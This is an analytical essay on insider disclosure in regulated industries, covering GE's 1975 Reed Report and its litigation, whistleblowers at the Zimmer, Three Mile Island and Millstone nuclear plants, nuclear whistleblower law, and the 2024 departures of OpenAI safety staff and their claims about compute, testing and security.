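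The group also wrote that its study "was not a safety review" and had found no reason to believe operating plants were failing to meet safety requirements. General Electric relied on both statements for the next decade. They describe the study's purpose accurately, but a fault that keeps a plant from running can also make it less safe. For example, a valve that leaks badly costs the owner money during a shutdown and might release radioactive material in an accident.

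### Two days in the company's offices

The NRC already knew of the study when Hubbard testified, because company officials had mentioned it to the agency's chairman and another commissioner during a casual conversation at San Francisco airport in August 1975. Everyone else learned of it from the congressional testimony. Judge Posner (1984), in *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, traced public knowledge of the report to what people from the company had said in hearings.

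On 23 and 24 February 1976, while the Joint Committee was still taking evidence, two senior NRC technical staff members read the report in General Electric's Washington offices. The NRC's general counsel had agreed that the agency need not keep a copy, because any government agency might leak it. The next day the two readers reported that they had found no safety concern that was new to the NRC, and no significant one that the company had failed to report.

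Their memorandum, which General Electric later attached to its own, shows that they had asked only whether the NRC knew of each problem, not how it found out. They also lacked the documents to settle one subject, quality assurance. Reed's group had seen company audits showing that staff had not always followed detailed procedures, but the report gave no specific examples. A General Electric representative told the readers that the company's licensing staff had looked into these cases and found nothing it had to report. The readers largely took the company's word and did not pursue the matter, partly because NRC inspectors already sampled the audit reports.

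The two readers had not kept a list of the safety issues either. In December 1977 Congressman John Dingell asked the NRC for every safety-related item in the report and what anyone had done about each. The agency could not answer and had to ask General Electric for the report or a list.

General Electric sent a list of 27 issues in March 1978. Its safety and licensing staff had drawn up the list in 1975 to check whether federal law required the company to report any of the issues as a substantial safety hazard. Dingell had asked a broader question, and the company acknowledged that the list did not necessarily include everything in the report that might bear on safety.

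In April the company let NRC staff and one of Dingell's aides see the report, again in Washington. By November the staff were working from 25 issues, because two of the original 27 had been folded into others, and they sorted them as follows:

| NRC staff's category, November 1978 | Issues |
|---|---|
| Final answer pending, with interim measures that the staff thought adequate for licensing | 8 |
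| Limits on operation that followed from the NRC's own requirements | 7 |
| Matters for the review of each plant | 4 |
| Already resolved | 3 |
| Quality assurance | 2 |
| A feature that General Electric had dropped from its designs | 1 |

The NRC staff did not substantively disagree with the company's account of the status of each issue. But in July the NRC had agreed to keep even the list of issues confidential. By then, staff from three congressional committees had seen the report or been briefed on it in private. People outside government could learn that these readers were satisfied, but not which issues the report covered.

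### The subpoena at Black Fox

Opponents of the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma, which was to use General Electric's reactors, tried to obtain the report through the licensing hearing. In May 1978 they asked the board to admit a new contention that the utility and the NRC staff had not properly assessed unresolved safety problems discussed in the Reed Report. The board refused in June and called their delay in raising it "inexcusable". Hubbard, by then a consultant to the intervenors, had known of the report since at least February 1976, and the intervenors themselves had filed a copy of his testimony that April.

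Hubbard's pointer gave them a document to ask for. It also left them with a weaker excuse for asking late than a group that had never heard of the report, because the board thought they should have asked for it from the time he pointed it out.

The intervenors got a second chance in October, when their lawyer was questioning a General Electric witness about intergranular stress corrosion cracking, in which stress and corrosion together crack a metal along the boundaries between its grains. The lawyer asked for whatever the Reed Report contained on their existing contentions. The board at first ordered the utility to produce the material on the 27 issues, but the utility did not have the report.

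As a compromise, General Electric then offered to write a new document describing every safety-related matter in the report and its current status, which the board could privately compare with the original. The intervenors rejected the offer because they did not want the board alone to check the new document.

On 17 October the board ordered the company or the utility to let the intervenors' side inspect the whole report. It reasoned that the intervenors could not question witnesses intelligently from a summary, and that the board should not judge a summary's accuracy without hearing from them. It issued a subpoena the next day. The board also thought that experts could inspect the report better than lawyers, and it named three experts, Minor, Hubbard and Bridenbaugh.

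The people who had told Congress about the report were about to help the intervenors read it. General Electric objected that all three opposed nuclear power, and especially the company's part in it. It also argued that the NRC had no clear power to punish consultants who broke a protective order, and that competitors could not forget what they had learned from a leak. This worry was legitimate, but former employees were also the readers most likely to know which passages mattered.

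The company's other objections, in its motion to quash the subpoena, were about relevance, lateness and need:

- **Relevance.** The intervenors had asked for material on their contentions, and the board had ordered the entire report. General Electric said that they had not shown that any of it bore on their case.
- **Lateness.** Nothing had changed since June, when the board had found that an inquiry into the report would certainly delay the hearing.
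- **Need.** The report was three years old and was not a safety review. With reasonable effort, the company said, the intervenors could have learned everything of substance about the safety issues from the NRC's own programmes.

The objection about lateness was strong, since the board had reversed itself within four months. Relevance is much harder to judge fairly, because people who have not read a document can rarely prove what it contains. The report did cover the subject of the lawyer's questions. Reed's group had noted stress corrosion cracking in the stainless steel pipes of several operating reactors, and had recommended that the company develop replacement materials and do more research. The NRC staff found in 1987 that neither they nor General Electric had singled out this passage in 1978. If the board had kept to its first order and covered only the 27 issues, the intervenors might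 never have seen the passage.

The argument about need is also hard to reconcile with the company's claim of secrecy, because a list of 27 subjects would seem to be little help to a competitor if all the substance was available elsewhere. General Electric answered that the list would reveal the company's own view of what was wrong with its product.

The two sides settled before the board ruled on the motion. Under an agreement of 5 January 1979, the board received the whole report in confidence, and the intervenors' lawyers received verbatim extracts on their contentions and the board's questions. The lawyers could also check the extracts against the full report. By refusing the October offer of a company summary, the intervenors had obtained the original wording and the right to check it.

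The licensing board based questions on the report and asked them in closed hearings. The utility withdrew its application in 1983, before the board reached a decision, so nobody can say whether the answers would have affected the licence.

### Eight years of requests

The settlement gave the NRC its first copy of the report, so the public could request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Leah Kosik, a Cincinnati lawyer, did so on 7 March 1979. A letter from the head of the NRC's records division (Felton, 1980) has her request attached, although the NRC's own history dates the first request to September 1979.

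The licensing board refused these requests because it had promised General Electric confidentiality. It had turned down five by January 1980, according to an NRC letter refusing another (NRC, 1980). Only board members could see the agency's copy.

The commissioners overruled the board on 9 October 1980. The commission had only four members at the time, and they split evenly on whether releasing the report would make it harder to get similar information in future. They treated the tie as a decision to disclose. They addressed harm to General Electric's competitive position in one sentence, stating that the staff had no adequate basis for concluding that release would cause substantial harm.

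The next day General Electric asked for its document back, which NRC rules normally allowed after the agency rejected a claim of confidentiality. The commissioners refused, saying that companies lost this right once someone had requested the document under the Act. The company sued on 17 October, and a federal court barred the document's release while the case continued.

The ruling on appeal took four years. Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in December 1984, agreed with the NRC on almost everything. He reasoned that if companies could withdraw documents whenever an agency decided to release them, the Act would not apply to anything they had submitted. He also rejected the argument that the protective order kept the report outside the Act. If it did, he reasoned, agencies could escape the Act by stamping papers "classified".

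Posner was also sceptical of General Electric's claim of competitive harm. The Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information if its release would do substantial competitive harm, but Posner held that the embarrassment of having criticised one's own product does not count as such harm. Westinghouse, the main competitor, had asked for the report, but most of the requests came from opponents of nuclear power, who wanted to embarrass the whole industry rather than move orders from one manufacturer to another. General Electric's main affidavit on competitive harm was two and a half pages long and did not name a competitor.

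An NRC economist, whom Posner calls Messier, had argued for releasing the report. Messier reasoned that publishing its suggestions would do General Electric little harm if the company had already adopted them, and that if the company had ignored them for five years, it could not be facing much competition.

Even so, the court sent the case back. The commissioners had not mentioned the company's affidavits or explained which staff advice they were relying on, so the judges had no reasoning to review. Posner thought a fuller explanation was unlikely to change the result. He added that General Electric might already have won through delay, because the report was becoming "an historical curiosity".

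In July 1986 the commissioners voted to keep withholding the report, this time to encourage companies to make similar studies and share them with the NRC. The court had asked them to explain their finding on competitive harm, but they answered with a version of the argument that had split them in 1980 and that Posner had found weak.

The requests had not made the report public, but a lawsuit between General Electric and the owners of the troubled Zimmer plant in Ohio led to the publication of some of its contents. The documents the two sides exchanged apparently included excerpts from the report, which a newspaper obtained and published in part. Other papers suggested that the NRC had conspired with General Electric to hide the report. On 2 June 1987 the NRC set up a task group to evaluate it again. The next day Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy, a campaign group, sued for the report's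 release.

NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1987) records that General Electric published the report at a press conference on 24 July. Excerpts had already appeared in the press, so the company had less to gain from withholding the full text, which it had kept from the public for more than eight years after Kosik's request. The disclosure resulted from a dispute with the company's own customers, who could demand documents in an ordinary court, rather than from the requests made over those years.

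### Whether it contained anything new

The 1987 task group reached the same conclusion as the two readers had in 1976. It found no safety issue that the NRC staff had not known about, and nothing that would justify restricting any General Electric reactor. The task group was evaluating its own agency's earlier judgement, but it published its reasoning issue by issue, which nobody had done before.

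Many of the 25 issues were commercial. If a core design left too little margin, for example, the plant's owner would have to cut power to stay within the NRC's limits, and would bear the cost. The company had since dealt with other problems through new fuel, better calculations or further tests. The report also covered the forces on the containments, which the NRC had been pursuing with plant owners since early 1975.

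The detail of the evaluation is less reassuring than its summary, however. The group found six more issues of safety significance that neither the NRC staff nor General Electric had highlighted in 1978:

| Issue in the 1975 report | Position in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Forces on a Mark III containment if a pipe broke while relief valves were discharging | The NRC required designers to combine the two loads and had approved General Electric's method. |
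| A jet from a broken pipe striking the wall that holds back the suppression pool | The NRC considered other loads on the wall more severe. |
| Leaking main steam isolation valves | Not fully resolved. |
| Weak control over the design of parts bought from suppliers | The company's quality assurance programme covered it. |
| Vibration of the jet pumps that circulate water in the reactor | Beams holding the pumps down had cracked at some plants, leading to redesign and inspections. |
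| Stress corrosion cracking in stainless steel pipes | Inspectors had found extensive cracking since 1975, and the NRC was about to issue new guidelines. |

The isolation valves show what General Electric's list could miss. These valves close the main steam pipes after an accident. Most plants had a leakage limit of 11.5 cubic feet an hour for each valve, but tests at some plants had found rates as high as 4,500. At such rates, the system for handling the leakage would probably not work. An NRC study published in 1986, using more realistic assumptions, put the tolerable rate at up to 1,500, still well below the worst results. With better maintenance, valves at Peach Bottom 3 in Pennsylvania that had typically leaked more than 3,000 cubic feet an hour met the 11.5 limit in seven cases out of eight, and the eighth leaked 14.7.

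The NRC already knew about the valves, so they were not new in the task group's sense. But Dingell had asked for all the safety-related items, and the resulting list left out one that was still unresolved nine years later.

The group also allowed one "possible exception" to its finding that nothing was new. A supporting report had recommended that General Electric put one part of the company in charge of power supplies for all its systems. When the NRC later reviewed River Bend, Perry and Nine Mile Point 2, it found that utilities disagreed about where the safety-grade part of the power supply to the reactor protection system began and ended, and that at least one was confused about its own plant. The staff believed that following the recommendation would have prevented much of this confusion, and they were considering whether to treat it as a problem for other plants too. The exception appears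 in the body of the evaluation but not in its abstract or executive summary.

The report could have given an intervenor mostly the company's opinion of itself. Reed's group had found no identifiable engineering organisation that independently evaluated whole reactor designs at critical points. It had also criticised the company for relying almost entirely on its suppliers to design important valves. The NRC staff saw commercial pressure as a safety problem too, because once a design was frozen without enough margin, engineers might be tempted to make up the difference with overly optimistic calculations. An NRC reviewer could know about every faulty valve without knowing that senior engineers elsewhere in the company attributed some of the trouble to how it designed and sold reactors.

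After the report's release, opponents sometimes claimed more than it supported. Twelve years of secrecy had probably encouraged people to imagine something worse. In 1989 the Ecology Center of Southern California asked the NRC to fix or close every General Electric reactor, and alleged that the report had recommended that the company stop selling them, though Jones had ordered the study to make them sell better. Butler (1990), in *2.206 Regarding BWR Design Problems*, relayed the agency's refusal, which repeated the findings of 1976 and 1987. The agency also thought the petitioner had confused two versions of the containment.

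### Radiation damage inside the reactor

One of the 25 issues shows how a warning about cost could become a question about safety. Reed's group wrote in 1975 that it could not be sure the permanent structures inside a BWR-6 would last forty years, because estimates of damage from radiation and corrosion were too uncertain. Owners might have to replace these parts early, which would require a long shutdown and expose workers to high radiation doses.

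The most exposed parts were the top guide, a grid that holds the upper ends of the fuel assemblies in line, and the middle of the shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. The 1987 task group inferred that the underlying concern was that the metal might weaken until these parts failed. General Electric's analysis indicated that a failure might hinder the control rods, but that they could still go in and shut the reactor down.

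In the early 1980s engineers recognised that radiation makes this kind of stainless steel prone to stress corrosion cracking. By 1987 inspectors had found cracks in the guide tubes for neutron monitors at six or more boiling water reactors, and in the handles and outer sheaths of control rods. The task group wrote that the top guide and shroud were "still unlikely to last the 40-year life" of the licence. If cracking badly weakened the assembly, an earthquake could break it in several places and might block the control rods.

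So twelve years of experience had strengthened the original doubt. The task group still thought that existing inspections would catch a part before it failed, and that radiation was unlikely to cause a safety problem. Its own description makes the claim about inspections hard to accept. The engineering code required a visual inspection every ten years, but a camera might not reach the places where engineers expected cracks. General Electric was still trying to develop an ultrasonic method that could reach them, and nobody yet knew for certain how much radiation the steel could take before it became vulnerable.

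The NRC could fairly say that it knew about the issue, but in 1987 it had no proven way to look for the damage. The second fact was more useful to anyone deciding how closely to watch an ageing reactor.

### The case for keeping self-criticism private

General Electric's broadest argument was that publishing one candid study would discourage future ones. Glenn Sherwood, its head of safety and licensing, said under oath in 1978 that such reviews depend on participants giving their frank opinions. The company compared this to negligence cases, where courts generally do not let a plaintiff use repairs made after an accident as proof of fault, because doing so could discourage repairs. The NRC's staff accepted the argument in July 1978, and the commissioners adopted a similar one in 1986.

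Posner replied that the NRC was "in the driver's seat". It could subpoena what it needed, and a manufacturer that withheld safety information would hurt its chances of getting reactors licensed. This is a good answer to the worry that companies will hide their studies from the regulator, but less so to the worry that they will stop writing them, since the NRC cannot subpoena a study that does not exist.

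The history of the report suggests that this second worry is exaggerated. General Electric ordered the study because unreliable reactors were costing it business, and it would have had that reason even if it had expected the study to be published. The company also said it had made critical internal reviews, including safety reviews, ever since it entered the nuclear industry. Neither General Electric nor the NRC named a study that anyone had abandoned for fear of disclosure.

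More plausibly, engineers who expect an opponent's lawyer to read their work may still do it but leave out the sentence that blames the marketing strategy. That would be a loss, because the company's managers need such sentences at least as much as intervenors do. Outsiders would also find the omission nearly impossible to detect.

The Black Fox agreement dealt with this risk better than the decisions before and after it. In 1976 the NRC had read the report without keeping even a list, and later it fought over whether to publish every page. The agreement kept the text from competitors, let the licensing board question witnesses about it, and let the company's opponents check that nothing relevant was missing. But it depended on those opponents already knowing that the report existed.

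## Plant workers' evidence and its legal protection since 1978

The Zimmer plant at Moscow, Ohio, whose owners' lawsuit brought parts of the Reed Report into the press, never ran as a nuclear plant. The owners gave up on it in 1984, when it was nearly finished. By then inspectors, a foreman and others who had worked on the site had described how the contractors were building it.

The plant workers who gave evidence knew things that design engineers and NRC reviewers did not. General Electric's managers could say whether a containment's design was strong enough, but only someone on the site could know whether the builders had followed the drawings, or whether an inspector had looked at a weld before signing for it.

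The NRC could check only a small part of this itself. Eighteen criteria in its rules, known as Appendix B, required the company building a plant to run a quality assurance programme. The company had to control its drawings, trace its materials, inspect the work and record whatever did not meet the specification. NRC inspectors checked samples and relied on the programme for the rest. A worker who knew the records were wrong could therefore cast doubt on parts of the plant where nobody had found a defect.

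### Thomas Applegate and the first investigation

Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* reports that Zimmer's construction problems were discovered almost by accident. In 1979 Cincinnati Gas & Electric, the utility that was building the plant, hired a private detective, Thomas Applegate. He came to believe that some of the plant's welds were unacceptable. The NRC's regional office investigated in 1980 and rejected his allegations.

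Applegate turned to the Government Accountability Project (GAP), which represents whistleblowers. In December 1980 GAP took his case to the Office of the Special Counsel, which had some power to make other federal agencies pursue such disclosures. In GAP's *Request for an Investigation Pursuant to 5 USC 1206(b)(7)*, Applegate accused the NRC's investigator, Gerald Phillip, of lawbreaking, mismanagement and abuse of authority.

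Another investigator, James McCarten, later told the NRC that Phillip had assigned him in January 1981 to look into four allegations from a former quality control inspector at Zimmer. Phillip was therefore still assigning work on the plant after Applegate had accused him. But in February the region's head, James Keppler, and seven colleagues met Applegate and his lawyer, Thomas Devine, and the inquiry grew.

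In August 1981 the NRC's internal auditors reported that the first investigation had been unsatisfactory and had wrongly rejected Applegate's allegations about the welds, according to a petition by the Miami Valley Power Project (1982), a local group, represented by GAP, that had intervened in the licensing case. While the NRC's inspector was reviewing the paperwork on certain welds, construction crews had been repairing the same welds without recording it. The paperwork was inaccurate, so reviewing it could not have shown whether Applegate was right. The regional office conceded that the faults in its investigation were not confined to this case.

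The new investigation's report, issued in November, listed 40 violations covering twelve of the eighteen criteria, supported by nearly 1,000 examples. Keppler called quality assurance at Zimmer "totally out of control". The NRC proposed a fine of $200,000: $50,000 for false records, $50,000 for harassing and retaliating against quality control inspectors, and $100,000 for failing to run an adequate programme. The Miami Valley Power Project described the fine as the largest ever for a plant under construction. The utility paid in February 1982.

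The utility had already agreed to ten corrective actions, which the NRC confirmed in a letter of 8 April 1981. One was to repeat every inspection its contractors made from then on. It also began a Quality Confirmation Program to check the quality of the finished work. The NRC's staff let construction continue in the meantime. According to the petition, they overruled their own investigators in doing so.

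### The contentions the commissioners dismissed

In May 1982, the Miami Valley Power Project asked the licensing board to admit eight new contentions, just as the board was about to issue a decision that would normally have ended its work on the plant. The contentions alleged, among other things, that the finished plant did not match its approved design, that nobody could trace the history of its materials, and that the utility lacked the character and competence to run a reactor.

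According to the group's reply in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's files, the utility called the group a "facade" and its motion "merely a vehicle for GAP". The utility had a stronger objection to a protective order the group planned to request, that would let only the board know the names of witnesses who still worked at the utility. The utility said this would deny it due process, and it is hard to question a witness about grudges or mistakes without knowing who he is. But the witnesses had good reason to stay anonymous, since the utility had just paid a fine that was partly for retaliation.

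*Review of Licensing Board Order Which Raises Sua Sponte Issues* (Bickwit, 1982) includes the board's ruling of 15 July, which the NRC's general counsel sent to the commissioners. The board agreed with much of the utility's case. It found that the intervenors had not said what they had recently learned, when they had learned it, or why they had waited six months after the NRC's November findings. The five factors it had to weigh in admitting late contentions were, on balance, against them. The board still admitted all eight contentions, using its power to raise serious safety issues itself. It thought the public interest overrode "legal niceties", and the NRC's staff had supported a hearing.

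On 30 July the commissioners ordered the board to dismiss them. As the Miami Valley Power Project (1982) explained in its petition for reconsideration, the commissioners believed that the staff could monitor the confirmation programme adequately and that its investigation would settle the issues. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed. He accepted that a hearing was not the most efficient method, but thought it necessary until the agency handled quality assurance better.

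The commissioners had reasonable grounds for their order, because the contentions were late and a hearing would not involve inspecting any welds. Their reliance on the staff is harder to accept, because the staff had asked for the hearing and the agency's auditors had found the staff's first investigation unsatisfactory. The order also prevented the utility's lawyers from cross-examining the workers and the intervenors from cross-examining the utility's managers.

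### How GAP used affidavits

On 20 August GAP filed the petition for reconsideration and a second petition asking the commissioners to halt construction. According to the Miami Valley Power Project's *Supplement to MVPP August 20 Petition to Suspend Construction of the Zimmer*, the second petition followed a three-month investigation and came with 205 attachments, including affidavits, company documents and news articles.

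GAP's lawyers took sworn statements from workers and compared them with the company's own papers. One comparison concerned the sketches that the main contractor, the Henry J. Kaiser Company, gave its crews to build from. At a meeting with the utility in February 1975, Kaiser said that inspectors would check finished work against the latest approved design drawings, and that every sketch would carry a stamp forbidding its use for final inspection. Richard Reiter swore in August 1982 that inspectors had checked piping almost exclusively against the sketches. A 1980 Kaiser memorandum recorded that inspectors were checking 49 packages of supports the same way.

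The sketches showed the work as the crews had built it, so an inspector who compared a pipe with its sketch would probably find that the two matched, even if both departed from the approved design. Reiter also swore that builders put changes into the sketches before anyone had formally approved them. James Tyner, a pipefitting foreman at the plant from 1973 to 1978, said crews had improvised changes when the design firm's staff were not available.

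Each kind of evidence strengthened the other. Reiter might have been mistaken or resentful, and a lawyer could have explained away the memorandum as an isolated lapse, but the combined evidence suggested that the practice was common and that Kaiser knew its own rule against it. Still, nobody had cross-examined the workers, and GAP had chosen the evidence to support its petition.

Some of the material that GAP obtained was not public. In answering one appeal over a transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acknowledged that Devine and the *Cleveland Plain Dealer* apparently already had copies. It still withheld parts of the transcript, arguing that an unauthorised disclosure did not remove its right to do so.

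### The stop-work order and the conversion to coal

The NRC's regional office sent the utility a formal demand for information on 24 September. In its reply, which is in the NRC's files, the utility attributed the demand to GAP's petition and said that answering it took more than 7,000 hours of professional work.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982) stopped all safety-related construction, including repairs, on 12 November 1982. The commissioners said the problems were discovered through allegations by present and former site workers and by GAP.

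By the end of September the utility's own reviews had identified about 4,200 departures from specification, but the utility had decided what to do about only 800 of them. It was reworking some 70 per cent of the welds on the structural steel, in some places before anyone had established whether the steel underneath was acceptable. About 100 welders at the site had needed to requalify. Figures Keppler sent to Congress showed that about 150 of the 208 steel beams in the control room alone were defective in some way.

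The commissioners concluded that the plant was "of indeterminate quality". To resume work, the utility needed an independent review of its management, a new plan to verify what it had built, and the NRC's approval of both.

Two of the five commissioners dissented. John Ahearne agreed with the findings but would not have stopped work immediately. Thomas Roberts objected much more strongly, pointing out that the plant was about 98 per cent complete, that Keppler himself had said the confirmation programme was finding the faults, and that most of the NRC's findings from it concerned procedures and paperwork. Two days before the order, the utility had offered to stop the repairs, bring in new project management and pay for an outside review.

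Roberts was right that thousands of recorded departures do not mean thousands of dangerous faults, since a missing signature could be counted as a departure. But the utility had to show that it had built the plant properly, and it had lost much of its ability to do so because records were missing or false. One remedy, described in *Time*, was to cut out a weld by each of the hundreds of people who had worked on the project and use it to accept or reject the rest of that person's work.

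On 21 January 1984 the owners announced that they would stop nuclear work and try to convert the plant to burn coal. Cincinnati Gas & Electric's *Motion for Withdrawal of Application* then ended the licensing case. The NRC had not refused a licence, and the previous month it had denied another GAP petition about the plant. The owners made the final choice, presumably with the cost of proving the plant's quality in mind. Even so, Zimmer is the clearest case since 1971 of insiders' evidence leading to a regulatory decision, because the commissioners themselves connected the two.

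### The polar crane at Three Mile Island

In early 1983 three engineers objected to how their employers were cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island. Unger tells their story sympathetically in *Rick Parks*, which accompanies an engineering society's award to one of them.

Laurence King directed site operations and nearly 300 staff for GPU Nuclear, the plant's operator. Edwin Gischel ran plant engineering and reported to King. Richard Parks worked for the contractor, Bechtel, which had lent him to King's department. All three were experienced, and Parks was enthusiastic about nuclear power, so they differed from the engineers who left General Electric to campaign against it.

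They disagreed with Bechtel about the polar crane, which moves heavy loads inside the reactor building. The 1979 accident had damaged it, and workers had rebuilt it with some parts that differed from the originals. The clean-up team wanted to use it to lift the reactor vessel's head, which weighed about 150 tons. Parks found that the team was skipping standard tests and changing the crane, perhaps sometimes without any record. A dropped load could have released a large amount of radioactive material.

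King's opponents told him these worries were trivial, but when he challenged them to sign for the crane personally, they declined. They also had a financial reason to hurry. The Department of Energy was helping to pay for the clean-up, and Bechtel got the money for each task only after finishing the one before. The engineers said the NRC's site office made matters worse by informally approving Bechtel's proposals before King's staff had reviewed them. Managers then used these approvals to press his department to agree.

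Gischel criticised the plan in a memorandum of 10 February 1983. King's superior urged him to fire Gischel, who had suffered a stroke the previous year and returned to work. GPU Nuclear's president then pressed Gischel to take a neuropsychological test, and revealed details of Gischel's confidential conversations with a psychologist hired by the company. On 24 February the company suspended King for a conflict of interest over a small consulting firm that senior managers had known about since at least November.

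Parks wrote his own memorandum that month and lost one of his posts soon afterwards. Someone later broke into his apartment and went through his papers, but the police never identified who. He found a lawyer through GAP and filed an affidavit with the NRC on 23 March. The next day Bechtel suspended him with pay, saying it wanted to protect him from his colleagues.

The NRC's Office of Investigations reported in September that the engineers' allegations about procedures were "not only substantiated" but "illustrative rather than exhaustive". The agency's offices did not agree about how the companies had treated the three men:

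| Engineer | What happened to him | Office of Investigations | NRC staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parks | Suspension after his affidavit | Harassment | Harassment | Transfer to a coal project in the Mojave Desert, then dismissal |
| King | Suspension, then dismissal on 23 March | Unjust dismissal | No impropriety | A job as an NRC inspector from summer 1984; private settlement with GPU Nuclear that October |
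| Gischel | Pressure to take the test, then a transfer | No justification for the test | No harassment | A job at a non-nuclear subsidiary |

In August 1985, more than two years after Parks's suspension, the NRC proposed to fine GPU Nuclear $64,000 for discriminating against him. The company appealed and settled for $40,000 in 1987. The clean-up eventually cost more than a billion dollars, so a fine of that size was unlikely to deter anyone.

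The crane lifted the reactor head in 1984 without an accident, but one of its two sets of brakes failed. Two years later the NRC cited GPU Nuclear for a hand-release mechanism that had been improperly added in 1982 and had affected the main brakes. This bears out Parks's complaint about changes to the crane. Unger thinks the engineers' protests may have prevented a serious accident, which is plausible, though the second set of brakes might have held in any case.

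### What the law protects

Parks had a legal remedy because Congress had added section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act in 1978. The section barred companies that held or were seeking an NRC licence, and their contractors and subcontractors, from dismissing or otherwise penalising workers for starting a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws or for assisting or testifying in one. It did not protect workers who had deliberately caused a violation of those laws.

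A worker had thirty days to complain to the Department of Labor. The department was supposed to investigate within another thirty days and reach a decision within ninety. It could order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay, and could also award compensation and legal costs.

In Parks's case the first stage worked quickly. By mid-May 1983 the department had found that he had suffered harassment and ordered Bechtel to give him back his job at Three Mile Island. Bechtel appealed, and as the appeal dragged on, Parks needed money and accepted a transfer elsewhere. He lost that job within months, spent two years looking for another in the industry and concluded that employers had blacklisted him. He eventually started a precision tool business.

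The original law was also unclear about workers who complained only to their own managers. In 1984 one federal appeals court held in *Brown & Root v. Donovan* that the law did not protect them, while another court held that it did. The first reading would have left workers unprotected when they followed the usual advice to raise a problem internally. Gischel's troubles, for example, began with an internal memorandum, nearly two months before he sent the company his affidavit for the NRC.

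Congress rewrote the section in 1992 and renumbered it 211. Workers now have 180 days to complain, and the law expressly protects reports to an employer, refusals to take part in a violation, and testimony to Congress. A worker has to show only that the report contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. In 2005 Congress extended the section to employees of the NRC, who until then had relied on other federal protections and on the agency's procedure for differing opinions. Congress also let workers take a case to federal court if the Labor Department had not ruled within a year.

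These changes deal with several of the weaknesses that Parks and Gischel ran into. But the section still protects the worker's job without addressing the reported hazard. The Department of Labor can reinstate an inspector without deciding whether the weld he reported was sound, and a worker who wins his case gains no right to present his evidence to a licensing board.

The NRC has a strong interest in hearing from plant workers. Federal auditors, quoted in the Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, found that plant operators, not the NRC, had first identified all sixteen significant events that the agency reported for 1993. The same report, by a group highly critical of the NRC, describes 24 allegations that Ann Harris, a Tennessee Valley Authority employee, made in 1988, including falsified records and cover-ups. The NRC confirmed 23 of them. About one, it remarked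 that poor quality assurance records at the Watts Bar plant were a "long standing, documented problem". It had said much the same of Pollard's charges in 1976. The remark about Watts Bar doesn't explain why the problem had lasted so long.

### George Galatis and Millstone

George Galatis was a senior engineer at Northeast Utilities, which ran three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. In 1992 he began to question how operators refuelled Millstone 1. They moved the whole core into a storage pool, sometimes within days of shutdown. The safety analysis had assumed that they would normally let the fuel cool for longer and move only about a third of the core. Moving more fuel sooner put more heat into the pool, so if the pool's cooling failed, operators would have less time to restore it before the water boiled.

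Galatis spent about three years trying to get the company to deal with this. In August 1995 he and We the People, a small campaign group, jointly petitioned the NRC to suspend the reactor's licence. Anyone can file such a petition, even when no licensing hearing is open, and GAP had used the same rule at Zimmer. Galatis understood the company's calculations and knew what the operators had been doing, and the group could publicise the case without fear of being fired by Northeast Utilities.

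The NRC did not grant the petitioners' request at first. In November it amended the licence to allow the operator to move the reactor's whole core. But Millstone 1 had just shut down for refuelling, and it never ran again. In January 1996 the NRC put all three reactors on its watch list of plants that needed closer attention. *Time* did not put Galatis on its cover until two months later, so the cover did not prompt the listing.

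The other two reactors shut down early that year and stayed shut for more than two years while the company checked whether they matched their licences. Galatis's petition was only one reason for the shutdowns. Inspectors had also found many problems unrelated to the fuel pool. In October 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast Utilities to hire an outside organisation to oversee how it handled employees' safety concerns, and made this a condition of restarting the reactors. In 1997 it fined the company $2.1 million.

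## OpenAI departures, exit agreements and disclosure law since 2024

George Galatis could compare what the operators did at Millstone with the safety analysis behind their licence. The researchers who left OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in early 2024 could hold it only to its own promises, because no American law specified how a developer must test a model or guard it from theft. OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign a contract that forbade them to criticise it.

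Four of the people who left OpenAI in 2024 became well known. William Saunders, a safety researcher, left in February. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, resigned in April, and OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner the same month. Jan Leike resigned on 15 May. He and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders, had led the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Saunders and Aschenbrenner had worked on that team.

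### What the four men disclosed

Leike's complaint was partly about computing power. When OpenAI set up his team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. On 17 May 2024 Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough. He gave no figures, but within days about half a dozen unnamed people told a Fortune reporter that the team had never received its share.

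That summer OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the promise as 20 per cent for safety efforts across the whole company. That version is easier to keep, because a company can count many kinds of work as safety. The original promise was loose too, since OpenAI could have given the team very little in the first year and still met it by the fourth. OpenAI hasn't published the allocation records that would show whether it kept its promise.

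Leike also wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He was well placed to judge, but his statement is an opinion about priorities that no allocation record could prove or disprove.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without prior approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied it at first, but after the article appeared it acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version of the model without the board reviewing them first. Kokotajlo also put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent. Microsoft's admission makes his account of events inside OpenAI more credible, but it is not evidence for that estimate.

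Other staff told the *Washington Post* anonymously that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024, into about a week. A member of the team responsible agreed that the schedule had been tight but denied that the company had skipped any tests. The two sides largely agreed about the timetable but disagreed about whether a week was enough, and no outside standard set how long such tests should take.

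Saunders and Aschenbrenner both raised concerns about security. Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that there were long periods when he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. An auditor with access to the old system settings could check this claim.

Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against foreign spies inadequate, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident. The next month the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives had told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI. The report supports Aschenbrenner's claim that an incident occurred, but not his account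 of why he lost his job.

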